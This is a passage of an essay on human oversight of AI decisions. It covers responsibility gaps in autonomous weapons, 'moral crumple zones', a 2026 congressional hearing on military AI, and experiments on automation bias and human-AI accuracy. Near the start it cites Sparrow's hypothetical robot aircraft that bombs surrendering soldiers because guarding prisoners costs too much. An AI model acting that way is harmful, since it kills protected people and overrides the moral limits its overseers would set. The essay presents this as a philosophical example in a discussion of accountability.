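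In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to war. He holds that a war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, because we owe the enemy and their grieving families at least that much. He imagines a robot aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

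Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while. But armies want robots for their speed, and he expects them to want to remove the approver for the same reason. His conclusion does not carry over directly to tools that draft plans, because his robot has goals of its own and can revise them. The argument is still current, though. According to the Irish Examiner's *International treaty to curb military use of AI 'urgent and essential'*, the Harvard law lecturer Bonnie Docherty planned to tell an Irish parliamentary committee that it would be difficult to hold operators or companies accountable for a machine they cannot understand.

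### The moral crumple zone

Somebody usually takes the blame even when nobody can fairly bear it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator, who had only limited control over the technology, protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, and a misleading reading led the operators to think there was too much. They shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed "human error" in a front-page headline. It later emerged that managers had ignored persistent trouble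 with the filters whose blockage started the accident.

In the crash of Air France Flight 447, the automation made it harder for the pilots to recognise that they had stalled the aircraft. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated the sensor reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly began to lower the nose, the reading became valid and the warning returned. Airbus already knew that ice could block the airspeed sensors on this model and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the system's feedback, but American headlines concentrated on the pilots.

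Elish's most recent case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its software misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's software was driving. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but video showed her glancing down just before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and Uber faced no criminal charges.

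These operators did make mistakes, and at Three Mile Island the power to override an automatic system made the accident worse. The cases show that the public can blame an operator too much, but not that she deserves no blame. The public also doesn't always blame the operator. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses after technicians entered commands quickly, but the press and the lawsuits blamed the software and its manufacturer. Elish points out that this story became public only after months of inquiry, and suggests that crumple zones form most easily just after a highly publicised accident. Her examples illustrate the pattern but do not show how common it is. She also acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer overall.

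### What real control would require

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions a system must meet to be under "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons.

They call the first condition *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If a commander would call off an attack because children are present, the system must detect the children and stop the attack. A program can fail this condition while giving correct answers. One that distinguished wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Someone approving its answers would have had no reason to object as long as only the wolves were photographed in snow.

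The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also be able to understand that others may rightly blame her for those effects. These two kinds of understanding can be split between people. Programmers may know the system's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the system. Then nobody meets the condition, even if the commander approves every attack.

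Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and a system that meets both can still be used to do wrong. A commander who deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over the weapon, so she is clearly to blame.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) describes two conditions that an individual overseer needs to meet. She must understand why something is going wrong and how to prevent it (the epistemic condition), and her actions must cause or contribute to the outcome (the causal condition). The study tested how people feel when an AI system narrows their choices. 274 people watched video from a delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to respond to each of ten emergencies. The screen showed six actions, and a simulated AI let them choose from all six, four, two or only one. The AI always left the correct action available,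 except in the last round, when every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure.

People with only one option were faster and more accurate in the first nine rounds, but they felt less responsible for a crash, less knowledgeable and less causally involved. Their higher accuracy is unsurprising, because the one available action was always right. Accuracy and how responsible people felt did not differ significantly between two, four and six options. Everyone could also reject all the actions, but people did so in under 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone.

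This experiment measured how volunteers felt when no real drone was at risk, so it cannot show who would be responsible. But it suggests that a second button may be enough to make an overseer feel responsible, and a company could exploit this by adding a useless one. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They also ask whether the law should require a human overseer where safety improves only once the overseer has no meaningful choice left.

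### The September 2026 hearing

These arguments have reached the US Congress because armed forces now use AI for much more than steering weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes them using it to help choose targets, decide how much force an attack needs and weigh the likely harm to civilians. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives held a hearing on the subject. Its official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from universities, research institutes and human rights groups, and none from the Pentagon or an AI company.

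"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, in testimony that Military Times reported. She said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that small changes in the input to a statistical AI system can greatly change its output, and that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it reached a recommendation. The Pentagon wants more speed, as Sparrow predicted. Its 2023 AI strategy listed among its aims "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it.

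The commission opened with an example from Iraq in 2004. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in the face of one of them and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The example shows what a person can do with direct information and the authority to hold fire. But Ellison was not reviewing an AI's output, and someone approving a target on a screen would probably not have seen the man's face.

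A more recent case shows how hard it can be to find out whether AI was involved. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, a cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school was next to a naval installation and had been inside the same compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. US military investigators said American forces had probably fired the missile. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped to identify the school as a target, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by the time of the hearing. Without them, the public cannot tell whether a program's error, an outdated map or a planner's mistake led to the strike. The strike is therefore not evidence that AI chose the wrong target or that a person approved its choice too quickly.

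### What sceptics would change

The most direct remedy is to limit the pace of review. If a proper check takes six minutes, no reviewer should get more than 80 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and an organisation that has more to review must hire more people or use the system less. The EU's oversight duties set no such maximum. Mysyshyn wants tests to include realistic time pressure and to establish whether operators can interrupt the system in practice. Spatola would also test whether reviewers still catch failures after using the system for a long time.

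Better records would show how closely people check AI recommendations before approving them. A log could record how long the reviewer spent, what she opened and whether she overrode the recommendation. A low override rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking, but if 1,000 approvals took four seconds each, the second explanation is much more likely. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved. Better reporting needs staff, but an inspector general's review in May found that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost personnel and the funding for its data platform.

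Sceptics also want the people who designed a system, bought it or ordered its use to answer for it alongside the operator. Elish observes that "human error" usually means an error by the operator, although designers are human too. An inquiry into a wrong approval could ask who set the daily quota, who accepted the test results and who decided what information the screen would show. Each of these people can blame another, so before using the system, an organisation would have to name the person who meets the tracing condition.

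The strictest remedy is to forbid a system wherever nobody can review its decisions. If applied to everything, this rule would ban the software that pulls an F-16 up when its pilot has blacked out. A narrower rule would let an organisation use a system that works too fast for review, but would not let it cite human review as the safeguard. The organisation would have to justify the system by its test results, the limits on its use and the accountability of whoever authorised it.

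### Control exercised earlier, and the cost of refusing

That narrower rule brings the sceptical view closer to its critics, who say that people can exercise responsibility before the system runs. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the commission that if commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within limits that people have set. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's similar argument that a commander keeps control of an autonomous weapon by following NATO's targeting procedures before launching it. They agree that control need not be close in time to the attack, but doubt that procedures are enough, because a commander can follow every step and still misunderstand what the weapon will do.

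Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what a robot does. This would give the public someone to hold to account, and the risk of disgrace might make a general ask harder questions before deployment. But this arrangement would not help anyone notice that a particular target is a school. Rules made in advance can also be bad. Mysyshyn warned that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct that assumption.

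The other reply is that people also die when a more accurate system is refused. If the 1,000 decisions in the worked example are about whether to operate, a hospital that rejects the AI because nobody can review it properly makes 250 mistakes instead of 100. Matthias himself thought that society could not do without such systems. Feldstein noted that AI can also verify intelligence and detect changes in images. Such software might have flagged the wall in Minab, though nobody has published what the planners knew.

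This reply is stronger in medicine than in war, because a faster targeting system can create more targets, while a hospital's AI does not usually create more patients. If people choose 100 targets and get 10% wrong, they make 10 mistakes, but if an AI system gets only 5% wrong and lets an army strike 1,000 targets, there are 50. To know whether the system saves lives, the army would have to count its strikes and check afterwards what it had hit. Feldstein asked the commission how much of this the Pentagon was doing.

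## Does a human final decision improve on the AI's own?

Decisions are easier to check in an experiment, because the researchers already know the right answers. They can score people alone, an AI alone, and people who make the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. When the AI alone does better than people alone, people who see its advice have seldom scored higher than the AI alone, although there are exceptions.

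### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so their scores could not be compared directly. Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Hedges' *g* also includes a small correction that keeps small experiments from exaggerating the difference. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means that people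 with AI scored 2.3 points lower than whatever the researchers compared them with. The 106 experiments produced 370 of these effect sizes.

| People with AI, compared with | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The person alone, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
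| The AI alone, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people do better than they would have alone. But on average, an organisation that cared only about the measured score would have done better using whichever of the two was stronger by itself. A hospital that tests only whether its doctors improve with AI will probably find that they do, and may never learn that the AI alone would have scored higher. Vaccaro and colleagues also found signs that journals had favoured experiments in which AI helped people, so the +0.64 may be too high, but they found no such signs for the −0.23.

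Results varied widely, even within one study. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, below the AI's own 73%. People identifying birds, with the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI, were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

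The type of task mattered too. The average *g* was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance. A staff officer who rewrites a machine's draft plan may therefore be more likely to improve the result than one who can only approve or reject it.

The AI systems in these experiments are now old: GPT-4, the model used in several of the medical trials below, came out only three months before the period ended. The averages therefore cannot predict how well people will do with the AI of late 2026. But if AI now outperforms people at more tasks, more decisions resemble the experiments in the last row of the table, where the person's involvement worsened results the most.

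### Taking advice in the 1,000 cases

When advice opposed their own view, the person in the worked example accepted 34% of it when it was right and rejected 80% of it when it was wrong, and so got about 812 of the 1,000 decisions right. These rates are Berger and colleagues' averages across other tasks, so the calculation is only an illustration.

With 675 cases where both are right, 225 where only the AI is and 75 where only the person is, the total is

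675 + 225 × 0.34 + 75 × 0.80 = 811.5.

Compared with working alone, the person corrects 76.5 of their own mistakes and abandons 15 right answers. They still end up with about 88 fewer right answers than the AI's 900.

To match the AI while still rejecting 80% of wrong advice, the person would have to accept correct advice about 73% of the time instead of 34%.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
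|---|---|---|
| 34% | 80% | 811.5 |
| 34% | 100% | 826.5 |
| 73.3% | 80% | 900 |
| 83.3% | 50% | 900 |
| 90% | 80% | 937.5 |

The second row shows that making people more vigilant may not be enough to solve the problem. Someone who never falls for wrong advice still stays far below 900 if they accept only a third of the right advice. Most of their lost decisions come from keeping their own wrong answers.

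The same habits do much less harm when the person is the stronger partner. Suppose the person is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, again with independent errors. Both are right in 560 cases, only the person in 240 and only the AI in 140. With the borrowed rates, the total is 560 + 140 × 0.34 + 240 × 0.80, or about 800, the same as the person alone. A preference for one's first answer thus loses 88 correct decisions when the AI is stronger and almost none when the person is. This may explain part of the split that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but not why people who were better than the AI gained from it. Their gain suggests that they also had some skill at telling good advice from bad.

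### Doctors, AI, and doctors with AI

Medical studies have since tested stronger AI systems. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half had only their usual reference tools, and the other half also had GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors might have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

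A later trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, tested a way to make the exchange more productive. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed a case independently. The system then wrote a synthesis that showed where the two agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. In one version the clinicians saw the AI's opinion first, and in the other they gave theirs first. Clinicians did clearly better in both versions than with the usual tools. Their average was lower than the AI's alone in both versions, but neither difference was significant.

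Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded what physicians did when the AI's answer contradicted theirs. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering alone, they saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and made a final choice.

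| | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

The last figure in the table is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues published. The physicians' initial answers were right in 521 of 736 decisions, and the AI was right in 473 of those 521 and wrong in the other 48. The AI was also right in 171 decisions where the physician was initially wrong, for a total of 644 right answers out of 736.

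These physicians handled advice much better than the person in the calculation above. When the AI disagreed with them, they accepted its advice 64.3% of the time if it was right and rejected it 64.6% of the time if it was wrong. But the AI was right in 171 of these disagreements and the physician in 48, so to beat the AI, physicians had to reject wrong advice at more than 3.6 times the rate they rejected right advice, and they did so at only 1.8 times the rate. They ended with 608 correct decisions, 36 fewer than the AI.

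The citations strongly influenced the physicians. When they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, they accepted 76.9% of correct advice that disagreed with them, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also rejected only 34.8% of wrong advice when they saw support, compared with 92% when they saw none. These last two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Nobody randomly assigned good or bad citations, so the citations may not have caused all of the difference.

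In the disputes where physicians saw no source supporting the AI's advice, the AI was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. The AI was less reliable there than elsewhere, so the physicians were right to be warier, but they overruled it too often.

This AI used an open-weight model, Llama 4 Scout. On a larger set of questions, the same system with GPT-5 got 93% right. With a better model the AI would make fewer mistakes for a physician to correct, and the required ratio would rise again.

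Other medical evidence is also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises another trial by Goh and colleagues, in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. They did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. It also reports that recent reviews find an average benefit over doctors alone, though the underlying studies have substantial risks of bias.

### Why experts misuse good advice

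One possible remedy is to show the advice differently. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether sellers' prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw its explanations, its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details, or both.

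The group with the least information got 61.8% of decisions right, and the group with the most got 66.9%. Accepting all of the AI's advice would have scored 75%. The group with the most information did better mainly because it agreed with the AI more often, rather than because it judged the advice better. It accepted 77.4% of the AI's right advice, compared with 67.8% in the other group, but rejected only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. In both groups, people were only 12 or 13 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice than right advice.

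People found the AI's advice especially persuasive when they could see that its verdict from the photographs matched its verdict from the technical details. They then rejected only 25% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when they could not see that the verdicts agreed. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or not. Participants never learned the right answers, so they had no chance to discover that agreement did not make the advice more reliable. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much the advice helped overall.

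*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, also found that the format of an AI's advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy. A standard answer raised accuracy by five percentage points over no advice and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5 points, but either gain could be due to chance. As with the used cars, a format may raise accuracy by making physicians more likely to agree with the AI.

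An earlier radiology experiment, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), offers a fuller explanation. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays, sometimes with only the image and sometimes also with an AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 algorithm, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with five experienced specialists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.

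The clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, but the AI's predictions did not improve them on average, even though the radiologists moved their estimates towards those predictions. The radiologists did better with the AI when it was very confident and worse when it was uncertain. It also helped when they were unsure and made their assessments worse when they were confident.

Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two readings as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

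Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has pneumonia. A hazy patch on the X-ray raises her odds to three to one, or 75%. The AI also gives odds of three to one. If its evidence were independent of hers, she could multiply the odds to get nine to one, or 90%. But if the AI is responding to the same patch, its estimate adds almost no new information, and she should stay near 75%. Multiplying the odds would then count the patch twice and make her much too confident.

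In the researchers' model, double counting can make a radiologist's decisions worse, but underweighting the AI cannot by itself, because she still gains something from the advice. They conclude that a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, unless training or some other measure corrects these mistakes. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since argued in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol that AI and radiologists should have clearly separate roles (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025).

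### When a weaker person still helps

A person who is less accurate than the AI can still improve its decisions if the two make different mistakes. In the bird experiment, if the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time, which is high enough to allow the 90% they reached together. But different mistakes don't guarantee better decisions. On the same assumption, at least one would have been right about 88% of the time with the hotel reviews, yet people with AI scored 69%.

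To use the opportunity, the person needs a way to recognise the cases where they know better, which private information can provide. Suppose a doctor is right only 60% of the time overall, and the AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. In 20 cases, the patient tells her something that is missing from the file, and she overrules the AI only in those. If she corrects an AI error in 18 of them and introduces an error in the other two, the number of correct decisions rises to 916. Her lower overall accuracy does not reduce this number, because she defers to the AI in the other 980 cases.

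The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports the first part of this argument, since the patient's history contained useful information that the AI lacked. But having this information was not enough, because the radiologists combined it badly with the AI's predictions. The advantage may also be temporary. The researchers say that logistics and privacy law made it hard for hospitals to use patient histories to train AI, and both obstacles could shrink.

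Confidence can also help to sort the cases, if it is higher when an answer is right. Li and Steyvers (2025) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy* with 110 people, who watched coloured dots move down a screen and judged which of four colours was most common. They then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. Before seeing the advice, they were right about 55% of the time. All four versions of the AI were right 66% of the time, but they differed in how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

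With an AI whose confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, people were correct 67% of the time, about as often as the AI. With an AI whose confidence was almost always higher for right answers, they reached 78%. People also reached 78% with an AI that was right only 55% of the time but whose confidence was equally informative. A less accurate AI can therefore be the better adviser if its confidence shows people when to ignore it.

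In the model Li and Steyvers use, a person should follow the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is higher than their own. Suppose a planner is 70% likely to be right about a route. If the tool is right 95% of the time when it reports high confidence and 60% when it reports low confidence, she should follow only its high-confidence answers. If even its least confident answers are right 80% of the time, she should always follow it, and its confidence doesn't affect her decision. Anyone whose own answers are no better than guesses should also always follow it.

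The person's confidence has to be informative as well. In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Li and Steyvers combined existing human and machine answers about noisy images and found that better confidence judgements from either side could improve the joint result. They cite earlier work by Steyvers and others which found that a pair can outperform both members only if the gap between their accuracies is small enough. The acceptable gap depends on how closely their confidence coincides.

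A trivia tournament shows how well a weaker person can do under favourable conditions. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) put 23 experienced players into teams, each with up to three people and two AI programs. For some questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw the AI programs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer.

| Answers to the team questions | Correct |
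|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI answers | 42.6% |
| One of the two AI programs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The right AI program every time, if either was right | 77.5% |
| Players' final answer | 81.4% |

The teams beat even a hypothetical player who always knew which of their two AI programs to follow. In 5.5% of cases, they reached a right answer that neither the players nor the AI programs had given at first. The players were also good at recognising when they did not know the answer. In about half of the decisions, they had no answer or had little confidence in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

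The open questions may have made this easier. Someone who cannot name a conquistador knows it, but someone asked whether a tumour is harmless can always choose an answer and may then stick to it. Players could also check a proposed name against the clues, even if they could not have remembered it themselves. Explanations that cited particular clues helped them abandon wrong answers more often.

But the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI had different weaknesses, and ordinary work may not provide such questions. Several people discussed each answer, so the study did not compare one person with one AI. The AI programs' accuracy also ranged from 30% to 80%, so the best might have come close to the teams' accuracy without human help. Agreement could also mislead the players. When one AI program confirmed their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they failed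 to switch in roughly six cases out of ten.

### What a test score leaves out

All these experiments test people on questions someone else has prepared. A written medical case contains the symptoms its writer thought important, so the doctor and the AI start with the same facts. In a clinic, the doctor may have to notice that a patient is hiding a drinking problem or has stopped taking a drug. Trials based on written cases don't measure this skill.

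A doctor who notices something the AI has not been told could enter it and let the AI decide, so noticing it is not enough reason to give her the final say. Her having the final say improves the decision only if she would use the new fact better than the AI would. A fair trial would therefore compare a doctor who makes the final decision with one who only supplies the information and leaves the decision to the AI.

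Most of the experiments also count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that, in fields such as radiology, a person who lowers average accuracy may still be useful if she prevents rare but very harmful errors. Suppose five of the AI's 100 errors in the worked example would each kill a patient, and a hospital counts each fatal error as 50 ordinary ones. The AI's total is 95 + 5 × 50 = 345. The person who takes advice at the borrowed rates makes about 188 errors. If she prevents four of the five fatal errors and adds none herself, her total is 187 + 50 = 237, so patients are better off with her despite her lower accuracy. If she prevents only one, her total is 184 + 4 × 50 = 384, and they are worse off.

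The case for the doctor's final say then depends on how many of the AI's fatal errors she catches. These errors are rare, so a random test could easily contain none. A hospital would have to collect dangerous errors deliberately and see how many its doctors stop. It would also have to count the dangerous errors that doctors introduce when the AI is right.

Some evidence suggests that doctors can fail to notice when a program has become unreliable. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians received systematically biased recommendations from an AI. Their diagnoses became less accurate even though they were free to reject the advice, and pictures explaining the AI's recommendations did not remove the effect. To protect patients, a hospital would need another way to detect this kind of fault, such as regularly comparing the program's answers with later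 test results.

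## Does training teach people when to rely on AI?

Most of those experiments tested people who had never practised with the AI, so defenders of the human final say can still hope that training would help. But a higher score after a course does not prove that people have learned when to rely on the AI. The person in the worked example accepted 34% of opposing advice when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. The table shows the possible effects of three hypothetical courses.

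| Effect of the course | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 34% | 20% | 812 |
| More suspicious of all advice | 20% | 10% | 788 |
| Readier to follow all advice | 60% | 43% | 853 |
| Better at telling right advice from wrong | 60% | 20% | 870 |

If training makes people more willing to follow all of an AI's advice, their decisions improve only because the AI is usually right. A trial therefore has to record how people respond to both correct and incorrect advice.

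### Warnings and instructions to check

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments from the 1990s, describes one in which 80 students flew a simple computer simulation. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. On 100 occasions they had to press a button, for example because a gauge had entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that told them when to act and what to do.

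The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong direction on another six, so it was 94% reliable in each respect. The students knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map never did, so anyone who looked at the instruments could have caught every error. The table gives the average number of correct responses, calculated from Skitka's results.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
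|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong direction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the overall score by five points. But students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Someone who always obeyed the aid would have got 88 events right, only slightly fewer than the students who had it. Those students would have got about 95 if they had used its correct prompts and still watched the instruments as closely as the other group, so training could add up to about six points.

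The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%, yet they still followed most of its wrong directions. A course that only lowers people's trust in a system may therefore not change how much they rely on it.

Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 students. Some worked alone and others in pairs, with a copilot who helped to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. Half saw the word "Verify" with every direction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training:

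- Some learned that they could check the aid's directions against the instruments.
- Some learned that they must check every direction.
- Some also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them.

On average, the students who learned about the errors followed 2.59 of the six wrong directions, while those who learned that they could check followed 3.84 and those who learned that they must check followed 3.31. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second crew member made a detectable difference. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

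Explaining the errors removed about a third of the commission errors, while ordering people to check did little. Explaining did not help with omissions. One likely reason is that a wrong direction gives people something to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the system gives no direction. A radiologist can learn to look twice at every spot the software marks, but looking for what it failed to mark means searching the whole scan again.

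Skitka compared the trained groups on their errors, not on how often they followed correct directions, so her comparison can't rule out that training made students more reluctant to follow the aid in general. This matters less in her simulator, where students could glance at a gauge to see whether the aid was right, than in a hospital, where a doctor who doubts the aid may have nothing reliable to check it against.

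*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Training can still be useful if it makes the bias less frequent. Skitka's students followed 43% of the wrong directions even after the best training, but cutting such errors by a third would be worthwhile in a cockpit.

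### Practising with failures

Instructors can also let people experience a failure instead of only describing one. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, later excluding one. The students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could open displays to check the system themselves.

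Participants first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid, after a warning that it could fail. The aid worked perfectly for half of them and failed to detect two of ten faults for the others. The experimenters gave this second group feedback after each training unit to make sure that they had noticed the failures.

In the test that followed, the aid detected the first nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received a warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had already seen the aid fail. Those who had seen it fail also checked the system more often when no alarm was sounding, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

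This is one of the clearest successes for training, and it concerns omission errors, which Skitka's lessons had not reduced. But the experienced group's advantage was gone the next time the alarm failed, three faults later, when 22% of the warned group and 18% of the experienced group failed to notice. The warned group had apparently learned the same lesson from one failure during the test. Learning this way is harmless in a simulator, but at work the first failure may kill somebody.

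The training also did not carry over to the aid's other function. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, split almost equally between the two groups. Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse. People who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not check more while the alarm was silent.

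People in these experiments therefore learned about the particular failure they had seen and did not conclude that the whole system was bad. This is a kind of discrimination, but it means that a course has to include each important type of failure. For example, a staff officer who has practised with a planning tool that picks the wrong sensor may still overlook a plan that leaves out a refuelling stop.

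More checking does not always lead to a better decision. Of the students who carried out the wrong repair, one in five had opened every display they needed to prove the aid's diagnosis wrong. They either did not understand the evidence or gave the aid's conclusion more weight. Teaching people to check is therefore not enough if they cannot interpret what they find.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and found that failures had an especially strong effect on behaviour. Instructors can use this, because a few well-chosen failures may influence trainees more than hours of smooth operation. However, someone who has just seen a rare failure may reject good advice for some time.

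### General knowledge of AI

Many organisations offer neither of these, and instead teach staff what AI is and how it works. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to find out whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently.

Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft, some of them partly hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

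Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the adviser was an AI, the chance that people changed their answer was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret this as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, novices avoid AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and the best-informed rely on it about as much as they should.

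The figures show that switching rose and then fell, but not that the best-informed participants relied on the advice the right amount. The 16% figure does not distinguish people who rejected right advice from people who rejected wrong advice, because both kept their first answer. Participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many would have gained by switching whenever the advice was right. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants reached the top of the scale by answering both knowledge questions correctly. The researchers also did not teach anyone about AI, and people who had learned about it on their own may have differed in other ways, such as being more confident.

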